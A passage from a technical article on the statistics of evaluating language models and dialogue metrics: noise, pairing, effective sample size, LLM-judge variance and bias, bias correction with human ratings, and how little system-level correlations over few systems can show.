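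A system-level correlation benefits in the same way, because hard inputs that all the systems share lower every average equally.

The statistical analysis has to take the pairing into account as well. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, the standard deviation of the noise in an average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing it from the differences on individual questions, or equivalently from

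$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two systems' scores on the same questions. Leaving out the last term overstates the uncertainty whenever the systems tend to find the same questions hard.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when a model solves about half of them. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so Wang also considers averaging over several answers per problem.

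| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, several answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, several answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Noise comes from both shared difficulty, which pairing removes, and the randomness of the answers, which extra answers reduce, so either step alone helps only moderately. Wang also compares two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised it to 3.5. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gains may differ for graded qualities such as fluency.

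### Correlated outputs

Averaging works less well when errors come in groups. If a user brings up a topic that a chatbot handles badly, several replies in that conversation will probably suffer together. Let the noise in any two turns of the same dialogue have correlation $\rho$. The noise in the sum of $t$ turns then has variance $t\sigma^2 + t(t-1)\rho\sigma^2$, which is $1+(t-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent turns. So $k$ dialogues of $t$ turns are worth

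$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{kt}{1+(t-1)\rho}$$

independent turns. This number is the effective sample size. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 dialogues of ten turns are worth 1,000/3.7, or about 270 independent turns. For a gap of $0.1\sigma$, the chance of ranking two chatbots correctly is then 88%, not the 99% that a naive count of 1,000 turns suggests.

Making dialogues longer reduces noise only a little, because a dialogue of any length is equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent turns, or 3.3 in this case. 100 dialogues are therefore equivalent to at most about 333 independent turns. An evaluator limited to 1,000 turns would learn more about average quality from 500 two-turn dialogues, equivalent to about 770 independent turns, than from 100 longer ones. But short dialogues would miss any problems that appear only later in a conversation.

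Similar groups occur in other tests. Miller compared standard errors that allow for grouping with naive ones, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage of text, the standard error that allowed for grouping was 3.05 times the naive one. Noise variance is the square of the standard error, so the questions reduced noise only as much as about a ninth as many independent questions would have. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each math problem into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so the size of the correction has to be measured for each dataset.

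*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, automatically accounts for grouped scores with a bootstrap that redraws whole groups rather than single scores. It also treats repeated answers to one question as a group, because counting them as independent would understate the standard error.

### Repeated answers and repeated judgments

An evaluator with a larger budget can add inputs, collect more answers to each input, or rerun the judge on each answer. Suppose there are $n$ inputs, $a$ answers per input and $K$ judge runs per answer. The noise variance of a system's average is then

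$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{input}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{na} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{naK}$$

New inputs shrink all three terms. New answers shrink the last two, and judge reruns shrink only the last.

Miller calculates how much extra answers help when scores are either 0 or 1 and the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the differences between questions remain. Miller advises against reducing the variance by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Doing so changes the model's behavior and can turn randomness in the answers into differences between questions, which extra answers don't reduce.

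In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) estimated such variance components for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Five language models answered the questions and graded all the answers from 1 to 10. For the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance was 1.53 between questions and 0.27 between answers to the same question. A further 1.49 was residual variance, which includes judge noise and differences in how the judges reacted to particular questions and answers.

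These estimates imply a standard error of 0.20 for 80 questions with one answer each and one judge. Collecting ten answers per question reduces it to 0.15, while using 800 questions with one answer each reduces it to 0.06 with the same number of judge calls. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated variance between answers to the same question was zero, so adding questions has an even larger advantage over adding answers. These standard errors don't include a judge's overall leniency or strictness toward a model, which adding questions doesn't reduce.

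Rerunning a judge on the same output and averaging the scores reduces only the judge's own randomness. Suppose that in the running example, noise that changes from run to run contributes 0.2 of the noise variance of 0.9, and noise that stays the same contributes 0.7. Even infinitely many reruns would leave a variance of 0.7. An evaluator with 100 outputs could reduce the noise in the average score just as much by scoring 29 more outputs once each.

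The random part can still be large enough to change individual verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate exceeded 20% on eight of the tasks. A majority vote needed an average of 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run verdict. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts on less evenly matched answers may be more stable.

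The 50-run verdict reflects only the judge's usual output, which can be wrong. GPT-4o-mini tended to pick whichever answer came first. Reruns in the same order would preserve this position bias, while swapping the order of the answers addresses it directly.

Scores can differ much more between judges than between runs of the same judge. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation of a sample's score over ten runs of one judge was 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality scored. Across three judges, it was 0.100 to 0.221, partly because some judges were more lenient overall. On faithfulness, for example, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini averaged 0.823. A judge's leniency doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for every system, but it becomes system-specific bias if it varies between systems.

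More data can make the reported uncertainty more misleading. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, intervals that ignored the choice of judge and prompt contained the true value less often as the sample grew. This happens because more data narrows the interval around a value that the choice of judge and prompt has shifted. Intervals that included this source of error still contained the true value 95% of the time.

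### FlowScore on DSTC9

Published results for the dialogue metric FlowScore can be compared with the noise model. Li, Zhang and colleagues built FlowScore from a model trained on Reddit conversations in *Conversations Are Not Flat* (2021). This model predicts how the next reply should change its internal representation of the conversation, and FlowScore compares that prediction with the change the chatbot's reply causes. A closer match over the whole dialogue gives a better score.

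The test data came from the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9). The organizers put 11 chatbots online and recruited unpaid users through Facebook advertisements (Mehri, Feng and colleagues, 2022, *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9*). Crowd workers later rated the conversations. Li and colleagues used 2,200 of these conversations, an average of 200 per chatbot, and each conversation had three human ratings.

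Yeh and colleagues computed both correlations between FlowScore and the human ratings.

| Level | Data points | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dialogues | 2,200 | 0.147 | 0.140 |
| Chatbot averages | 11 | 0.907 | 0.900 |

The noise model can account for most of this difference. Starting from 0.147, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.97 for averages over 200 dialogues. The observed 0.91 is a little lower, possibly because of chance with only 11 chatbots, unequal noise in the two kinds of score, or some system-specific bias. The chatbots also had different conversations with different users, so there was no shared difficulty to cancel out when comparing their averages.

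The chatbots' average human ratings ranged only from 3.61 to 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, and FlowScore still put them in nearly the right order. Its largest error was to rank the chatbot with the second-highest human rating fifth.

FlowScore did much worse on data from DSTC6, an earlier edition of the challenge with 40,000 rated replies. Yeh and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.064 for single replies and 0.352 for systems, and the second figure was not statistically significant. With so many replies, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict a system-level correlation close to 1, so noise that averages out cannot explain the low result. The weak agreement on single replies may have come from differences among replies from the same system, which largely disappear in the averages. FlowScore may also have consistently favored some systems over others, an error that no number of replies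 would remove.

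## Which errors remain after averaging?

Averaging does not remove system-specific bias, which is the average amount by which a metric overrates or underrates a particular system. Little noise remains on a large test set, so this bias largely determines whether the metric ranks two systems correctly.

### A bias that no number of outputs removes

The noise model needs one more term. Let $\beta_i$ be the metric's bias toward system $i$:

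$$m_{ij} = q_i + \beta_i + f_{ij}$$

Averaging shrinks the noise $f_{ij}$ but not $\beta_i$, which is the same in every score. The metric gives system A a higher average than system B with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(q_A-q_B)+(\beta_A-\beta_B)}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

A bias that both systems share cancels.

Suppose A is truly better by 0.1, the metric has a bias of 0.15 against A, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. As $n$ grows, the difference between the averages approaches 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, which has the wrong sign.

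| Outputs per system | Right order, no bias | Right order, bias of 0.15 against A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 49% |
| 10 | 59% | 46% |
| 100 | 76% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 13% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With one output per system, noise swamps the bias, and the metric ranks the better system first about half the time. Averaging over more outputs makes the wrong ranking more likely. At 10,000 outputs, the difference of −0.05 is 3.5 standard errors from zero, so a significance test would favor the worse system. If the bias were only 0.05, the metric would still rank the systems correctly given enough outputs, but it would need four times as many as an unbiased metric for the same reliability, because the bias halves the gap.

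Bias also limits how high the system-level correlation can go. In the running example, quality has a variance of 0.1 across systems. If the bias also has a variance of 0.1 and is unrelated to quality, the expected correlation with unlimited outputs is $0.1/\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.2}$, or 0.71. With 100 outputs per system, it is already 0.66.

Choosing the data more cleverly doesn't help much either, unless the judge's bias is also modeled. In an experiment from *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a Llama model compared candidates in pairs to find the best few with a small number of comparisons. A better rule for choosing comparisons, used alone, raised the share of top candidates found from 0.50 to only 0.51. Modeling the judge's bias instead raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82.

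### Where the bias comes from

Any feature that affects a metric's scores and differs between systems can bias the metric. Suppose a metric adds 0.01 to a reply's score for each word, regardless of quality. Differences in length among one chatbot's replies are noise, and they average out. But if B's replies are 15 words longer than A's on average, B gains 0.15 over A, as in the example above.

In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) looked for such features in metrics that need no human reference. For summaries, they studied faithfulness, or whether the article supports everything in the summary. The suspect feature was density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Summaries that copy a lot are usually faithful, but so are many that copy little.

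They used human ratings of 16 summarizers and two trained metrics, FactCC and DAE, which check whether the article supports the summary. The last two columns give pairwise accuracy, first for all the summarizers and then for those with faithfulness above 4.5 out of 5 and low density.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density | All pairs | Faithful, low-density pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
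| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 | 80% | 38% |
| Density alone | – | – | 81% | 40% |
| Adversarially trained metric | – | – | 85% | 59% |

Both trained metrics correlated more strongly with density than with the human ratings, and neither ranked systems better than density did. Among faithful systems that copied little, they did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. This may be due to chance, since the group contains only some of the 16 systems, but the metrics had clearly lost most of their usefulness there.

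The last row is the best evidence that density caused the errors. Durmus and colleagues trained a metric to judge faithfulness using an internal representation of the summary that was useless for predicting density. It ranked 59% of the difficult pairs correctly, while a version of FactCC built on the same language model without this constraint ranked 28% correctly.

For dialogue, the evidence is only correlational. On the TopicalChat dataset, scores from the trained metric USL-H correlated at 0.36 with reply length and 0.32 with human ratings. On DailyDialog, the correlation with length was −0.21. Such a metric could give higher scores to a wordy chatbot in one test and to a terse one in another. However, people may also prefer longer replies on some topics, so a correlation with length does not prove that length caused errors in the scores.

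Metrics that do use a reference can be biased against systems that phrase things differently from it. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, collected human judgments of several systems' answers to questions from the MS MARCO dataset. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, while only 1.3% were incorrect and scored above 0.5. Nearly all of these errors underrate correct answers, so averaging can't cancel them out, and a system that paraphrases more loses more points.

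A judge can also create bias through uneven error rates. Let $\theta$ be the share of a system's answers that are correct, $q_1$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the share of answers that the judge accepts as

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers ($q_1 = 0.9$) and rejects 80% of wrong ones ($q_0 = 0.8$). A system that is right 80% of the time then scores 76%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 62%. Both scores are off, but the order is correct. If the judge accepted 60% of the second system's wrong answers instead of 20%, perhaps because they sound more confident, that system would score 78% and rank first.

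*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that an unlimited number of pass/fail scores is enough to recover the true ranking of systems if the judge has the same error rates for every system and does better than chance. With three or more score levels, judge scores alone are not enough in general, even if the error rates are the same for every system.

An invented example shows why. A judge grades outputs from 1 to 3. It always grades 1s and 3s correctly, but it grades 80% of true 2s as 1s and the rest correctly. System A produces only 2s, so its true average is 2.0 and the judge's average is 1.2. System B produces 60% 1s and 40% 3s, so its true average and the judge's average are both 1.8. The judge applies the same rule to both systems but wrongly ranks B first, because it misgrades only 2s and only A produces them.

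### Biased metrics against noisy raters

Wei and Jia measured how much of a metric's ranking error comes from bias. They treat human ratings as an unbiased estimator with high variance, so the average is accurate over many ratings but can be far off in a small sample. A metric is a biased estimator with low variance, whose average hardly changes from one large test set to the next but may be wrong. When two systems are similar in quality, the metric can identify the better one more often than human ratings do, despite its bias.

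The 261 WMT systems all translated into English. Pairing those that competed in the same year and language pair gives 1,324 pairs. The summarization data come from SummEval, with 17 systems (136 pairs) and three expert ratings per summary.

When a metric and the human ratings disagree about a pair, either can be at fault. Imagine repeating the whole experiment many times. Let $N$ be the probability that the human ratings favor the wrong system, and $p$ the probability that the metric favors the right one. If their errors are independent, they disagree with probability

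$$pN + (1-p)(1-N) = (2p-1)N + (1-p)$$

The first term on the right comes from noise in the human ratings. The second is the metric's own error, which Wei and Jia split into bias and variance. If the metric usually picks the right system, its bias for that pair is 0 and all of $1-p$ is variance. If it usually picks the wrong one, its bias is 1, and variance reduces the error because the metric sometimes picks the right system on an unusual test set.

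For example, let $N$ be 0.05. A metric that picks the right system 90% of the time has an observed error of 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. A metric that picks the right system 10% of the time has an observed error of −0.04 + 0.90 = 0.86. The noise term is negative in the second case because a mistake in the human ratings can make a wrong metric look right.

Wei and Jia estimated these quantities with the bootstrap and averaged them over all the pairs. Each number in the table is a percentage of pairs, and the last three columns add up to the observed error, apart from rounding. BERTScore compares the meanings of words in an output and a reference, using a language model's representation of each word in context.

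| Data | Estimator | Observed error | Human noise | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Human ratings | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Translation | BERTScore | 10.2 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Translation | chrF | 12.4 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| Translation | BLEU | 14.1 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Summarization | Human ratings | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Summarization | ROUGE | 29.6 | −0.6 | 29.4 | 0.8 |
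| Summarization | BERTScore | 33.0 | −0.4 | 33.8 | −0.4 |

Bias accounts for 84% of BERTScore's error in translation and almost all of ROUGE's in summarization. An infinite test set would therefore barely improve either metric. The analysis assumes that human ratings have zero bias.

The bootstrap resamples the human ratings, so it can't detect a pair for which the whole set of ratings favored the wrong system by chance. When the metric ranks such a pair correctly, the method counts the disagreement as metric bias. Part of the 8.6% may therefore be sampling error in the human ratings.

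These results also describe an older generation of metrics. BLEU dates from 2002, ROUGE from 2004 and BERTScore from 2020.

### How many human ratings is a metric worth?

With few enough ratings, people make more ranking errors than a biased metric does. In the translation data, BERTScore with an unlimited test set was as accurate as about 600 human judgments per system. The WMT organizers collected more than that, which is why the human ratings in the table do better. In summarization, no metric came close to the experts at any number of judgments.

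Better raters would lower the break-even point, but only to a degree, because even a rater with no noise would face real differences between a system's translations. In 2019, single translation ratings had a standard deviation of 28.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Wei and Jia used repeated ratings of the same translations to separate rater noise (standard deviation 21.4) from those real differences (19.3). One noise-free judgment was worth 2.24 ordinary ones in 2019, and BERTScore matched about 300 noise-free judgments per system across the translation data.

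This limits what human evaluation can show about similar systems. Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a statistically significant difference of one point would take at least 10,000 perfect judgments, while the top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were less than three points apart. A 90% chance of just giving the better system the higher average would take about 1,220 perfect judgments per system under the noise model, or 2,730 ordinary ones.

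Metrics reach statistical significance more easily than human ratings do. BERTScore showed a significant difference in more than half of the pairs of translation systems for which human ratings showed no significant difference. But a significant result only means that the metric's average scores really differ, and bias can be the reason. When two systems are close in quality, even a small bias can exceed the true gap.

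### Can crowd ratings serve as the truth?

The comparison depends on the human ratings being unbiased. Wei and Jia acknowledge that the choice of raters and questions can change a ranking. In 2016, WMT collected ratings of grammaticality and adequacy (how well a translation conveys the meaning), and the systems ranked differently on the two. Measuring how much editing a translation needs can give a third ranking. Ratings can therefore be unbiased only with respect to a particular definition of quality.

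SummEval has ratings from experts and from crowd workers, and Wei and Jia found little agreement between the two groups at the system level. If both groups are supposed to measure the same quality, at most one can be unbiased. Collecting more ratings from a biased group would reduce the noise in its average but not the bias.

In translation, *Experts, Errors, and Context* found that metrics can agree with professional linguists more closely than crowd workers do. If the linguists are right, some of the 8.6% attributed to BERTScore's bias is actually the crowd workers' bias. The 8.6% could also understate BERTScore's bias. In the WMT data, raters judged each English translation against an English reference without needing to know the source language, and BERTScore uses the same kind of reference. If the raters and the metric both penalized good translations that were worded differently from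 the reference, their shared error would look like agreement.

The 600-judgment figure thus compares BERTScore with a large sample of the same kind of rater, and is not evidence that BERTScore can replace 600 judgments by professional translators.

### Smaller biases in newer metrics

Later metrics are less biased, but they still misrank some systems. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) studied XCOMET, a trained metric that correlated best with human ratings in WMT's 2023 task. For Chinese–English, experts had marked the errors in 1,177 translations from each of 15 systems. The experts' scores are 0 for a perfect translation and negative for a flawed one.

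The same XCOMET score corresponded to different average expert scores for different systems. Translations that XCOMET scored 0.7 received an average expert score of −5.2 if they came from Lan-BridgeMT and −10.2 if they came from NLLB-Greedy. The experts ranked Lan-BridgeMT first and NLLB-Greedy last, while XCOMET ranked them second and twelfth.

von Däniken and colleagues converted each metric score into the average expert score that it corresponded to across all systems. They then compared each system's average converted score with its actual expert average. XCOMET overrated NLLB-Greedy by 2.0 points and underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.8, a spread of 2.8. The systems' true averages spanned 4.5 points. The spread was 4.2 for BLEU, 3.9 for BERTScore and 1.6 for GEMBA-MQM, a prompted language model.

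To see how much of this was due to chance, they split each system's translations randomly in half and treated the halves as different systems. For Chinese–English, the largest spread for any metric was then 1.1, so chance cannot explain those results. The evidence was less clear for English–German.

But the spread overstates the harm to rankings. If a metric is noisy on single outputs, each score is weak evidence of quality, so the conversion moves every system's score toward the overall average. Good systems then look underrated and bad ones overrated, even if the metric ranks them perfectly. If the running example had no bias, the conversion would still shrink the differences between systems to a tenth of their true size.

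Changes in rank are better evidence of harmful bias. XCOMET put the system ONLINE-M last, below three systems that the experts had rated lower. It also ranked NLLB-Greedy two places too high in one of the study's other two language pairs and one place too high in the other.

### Correcting a metric with human ratings

A small random sample of human ratings is enough to estimate a metric's bias and subtract it. Suppose a metric gives a system an average of 3.60 over 10,000 outputs, and people rate 200 of them. On those 200, the metric averages 3.65 and the people average 3.45. The metric overrates this system by about 0.20, so the corrected estimate is 3.40.

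This estimate has no bias, but it could be noisier than the human average alone if the metric tracks single outputs poorly. Chaganty and colleagues avoid this with a control variate, a quantity with a known average that helps to cancel noise. Let $y_j$ be the human rating of output $j$, and let $g_j$ be its metric score after rescaling so that the scores of all the system's outputs have mean 0 and variance 1. Their estimate from $n$ rated outputs is

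$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\alpha g_j)$$

where $\alpha$ is the covariance between the metric and the human ratings. Because $g$ averages zero over all the outputs, subtracting it doesn't change the expected result, however biased the original metric was. If the sample happens to include too many good outputs, their metric scores tend to be above average and the formula lowers the estimate. If the metric is unrelated to the ratings, $\alpha$ is zero and only the human average remains.

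The benefit depends on two numbers. One is $\rho$, the correlation between the metric and the ratings that outputs would get from infinitely many raters. The other is $\gamma$, the variance of rater noise divided by the variance of true quality between outputs. The correction makes each rating worth

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

ordinary ratings. Chaganty and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method has a lower worst-case variance. In their data, $\gamma$ was about 1 for the overall quality of summaries. A metric with a correlation of 0.31, which ROUGE-L had for one question-answering system, would make each rating worth only 1.05.

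Across several tasks and systems, the metrics available in 2018 reduced the number of ratings needed by only 7–13%. With perfect metrics, each rating would have been as informative as 2.4 to 7.3 ratings used without a metric, depending on the task. Clearer rating tasks also help. When people edited a summary instead of grading it, the relative rater noise $\gamma$ fell from 1.00 to 0.36.

A metric can therefore rank systems well without reducing the number of human ratings needed. The unbiased metric in the running example ranks systems almost perfectly, but it would save no ratings because its within-system correlation is zero.

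Gao and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, apply the same idea to the difference between two systems. They use prediction-powered inference, a statistical framework from 2023 that is essentially equivalent to the control variate when the goal is to estimate an average. Let $D^h_j$ and $D^m_j$ be the differences between the two systems' human and metric scores on input $j$. People rate both outputs for $L$ inputs, and the metric also scores the outputs for $U$ others. The estimated difference in quality is

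$$\hat\delta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U}D^m_j+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}(D^h_j-\lambda D^m_j)$$

The metric's bias enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels for any fixed weight $\lambda$. With the best weight, the variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D^h)}{L}\left(1-\rho_D^2\,\frac{U}{L+U}\right)$$

where $\rho_D$ is the correlation between the human and metric differences.

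Systems A and B from the first example show how much this can help. Suppose the human scores also have a noise standard deviation of 1, people rate both systems on 200 inputs, the metric scores 10,000 inputs in all, and $\rho_D$ is 0.6.

| Method | Chance of ranking A above B |
|---|---|
| Metric alone, 10,000 inputs | under 0.1% |
| Human ratings alone, 200 inputs | 84% |
| Both combined | 89% |

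Without the metric, people would have to rate about 309 inputs to reach 89%. The correction cuts that by about a third, to 200, but reaching 89% still depends mostly on those rated inputs.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six translation datasets from 2022 to 2024 by hiding most of the human scores. They computed 95% confidence intervals from 800 unrated inputs and 20 to 200 rated ones. Intervals based only on GEMBA, a language-model judge, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

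With many unrated inputs, the share of human ratings saved is about $\rho_D^2$. A squared correlation of 0.4 saves 40%, making each rating equivalent to up to 1.67 ratings used alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation between judge and human scores of at least 0.4, a level that raised the effective number of ratings by about half. A negative correlation would also help, since $\lambda$ can be negative.

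The method can be unreliable with very small samples, because the weight $\lambda$ and the variance must be estimated from the few rated inputs. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard test could then find too many false differences between systems. A permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' labels, was more reliable. Rating both systems on the same inputs nearly always reduced the variance.

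### The limit on how many ratings a judge can save

Developers most need cheap evaluation for new models, which may be better than the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge less accurate than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model B on the same 80 and 10 more. B is more accurate, but graded against the judge's answers, A scores 95 and B scores 90, because a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

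A correction with true labels restores the right order, but it can't save many labels. For scores that are either right or wrong, Dorner and colleagues prove that, with randomly sampled data, no unbiased method can make each true label worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge's scores match the true scores no more often than the evaluated model is right (and at least half the time). Each label is therefore worth at most two, no matter how many outputs the judge scores.

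An accurate judge can help surprisingly little. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge scores 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones correctly. The judge then marks 18 answers as wrong, but 9 of them are right, so it rejects as many right answers as wrong ones. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.39, and each label used with the judge is worth 1.64 labels used without it. A judge that accepted every answer would also agree with the truth 90% of the time, but it would not reduce the number of labels needed.

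In tests on MT-Bench and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the gain from pass/fail judging stayed below two, often well below, except when strong judges scored Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass/fail verdicts increased the gain, but it remained below two for the strongest models.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum gain from prediction-powered inference rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Collecting more labels for the kinds of question where the judge is least reliable might also help, though such methods rarely gained more than a factor of two in their experiments.

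The theorem also applies to human raters. If the majority vote of crowd workers is less accurate than the model they evaluate, their ratings can at most halve the number of expert labels needed for a given precision, however many ratings the evaluators add.

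## What can a test on only a few systems show?

The sample size of a system-level correlation is the number of systems, so collecting more outputs from each system makes the data points more accurate but doesn't add more of them. A study of four systems also reveals a metric's bias for or against only those four. *ComperDial* (Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues, 2024) lists four earlier benchmarks for dialogue metrics, none with more than seven chatbots. A correlation over so few systems can make a useless metric look perfect or a good one look useless.

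### Perfect rankings by chance

Suppose a metric's average scores are unrelated to quality, so it is equally likely to rank the systems in any order. There are $N! = N \times (N-1) \times \dots \times 1$ ways to order $N$ systems without ties, and only one matches the human ranking.

| Systems | Possible orders | Chance of a perfect ranking | Chance of a perfect or exactly reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
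| 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 17% | 33% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 720 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A significance test gives a p-value, the probability that a useless metric would produce a correlation at least as extreme as the observed one. A two-sided test counts strong negative correlations as extreme too, so its smallest possible p-value is the figure in the last column. For four systems this is 0.083, so even a perfect ranking misses the usual 0.05 threshold. A p-value below 0.01 requires at least six systems.

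A useless metric is more likely to produce a nearly perfect ranking than a perfect one. With four systems, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.8. Of the 24 possible orders, three differ from the human ranking by one such swap and one matches it exactly, so a useless metric scores 0.8 or more one time in six. With five systems, one such swap gives 0.9, and a useless metric scores 0.9 or more about 4% of the time.

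A good metric can also be unlucky. Suppose that across all systems, the average human and metric scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The metric then puts a randomly chosen pair of systems in the right order with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

In a study of two systems, a metric with a true correlation of 0.9 would get a correlation of +1 about 86% of the time and −1 about 14% of the time. A useless metric would get +1 half the time. Neither result is strong evidence, and +1 is only 1.7 times as likely for the good metric as for the useless one.

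### The uncertainty of a correlation of 0.9

A published correlation is an estimate. As *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) puts it, the quantity of interest is the true correlation for inputs and systems like those in the study, and a confidence interval gives a range for it. The standard method for Pearson's $r$, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, first converts the correlation to

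$$z = \frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

With $N$ systems, $z$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N-3}$, so its 95% interval extends $1.96/\sqrt{N-3}$ in each direction. Converting both ends of this interval back to correlations gives the interval for the correlation.

For $r = 0.9$, $z$ is 1.47. With five systems, the interval extends 1.39 on either side of $z$, from 0.09 to 2.86, which corresponds to correlations from 0.09 to 0.99.

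| Systems | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

With five systems, a correlation of 0.9 could come from an almost useless metric or an almost perfect one. With three systems, the formula for the confidence interval divides by zero and gives no interval. The formula doesn't include the number of outputs. Collecting more outputs can raise the correlation by reducing noise, but this narrows the interval only to the extent that it brings the correlation closer to 1.

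Fisher's method assumes that the systems are an independent random sample from the population of interest and that their average scores follow a joint normal distribution. Real studies often violate both assumptions. Researchers usually test whatever systems are available, and several may be versions of one model, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated systems. A single outlier can also make the normal distribution a poor fit. The measured correlation also depends on which population the systems represent. *Benchmark Meta2 Evaluation* (2024) found that the agreement between several language model benchmarks and Chatbot Arena changed depending on whether the comparison included the top 5, 10 or 15 models.

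The bootstrap does not assume a normal distribution, but its intervals can also be wide. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives an interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the correlation between human ratings and ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, on SummEval's 16 or so summarizers. Computing ROUGE-2 on the whole test set, instead of only on the summaries that people had rated, narrowed the interval because it reduced the noise in the ROUGE-2 averages. The larger test set did not reduce the uncertainty from having so few summarizers.

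### USR's perfect correlations

*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) reported a well-known perfect system-level correlation for a dialogue metric that needs no human-written reference reply. The metric, also called USR, uses a language model in two ways. One component estimates how likely each word of a reply is, given the rest of the conversation. The other, trained on real and randomly chosen replies, estimates the probability that the reply belongs to the conversation. A formula fitted to human ratings combines the components into one score.

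The paper reports turn-level Spearman correlations of 0.42 on Topical-Chat, a set of conversations about interesting facts, and 0.48 on PersonaChat, where each speaker has an assigned personality. The 0.48 is for one component of the metric; the full metric reached 0.47. The system-level correlation was 1.0 on both datasets.

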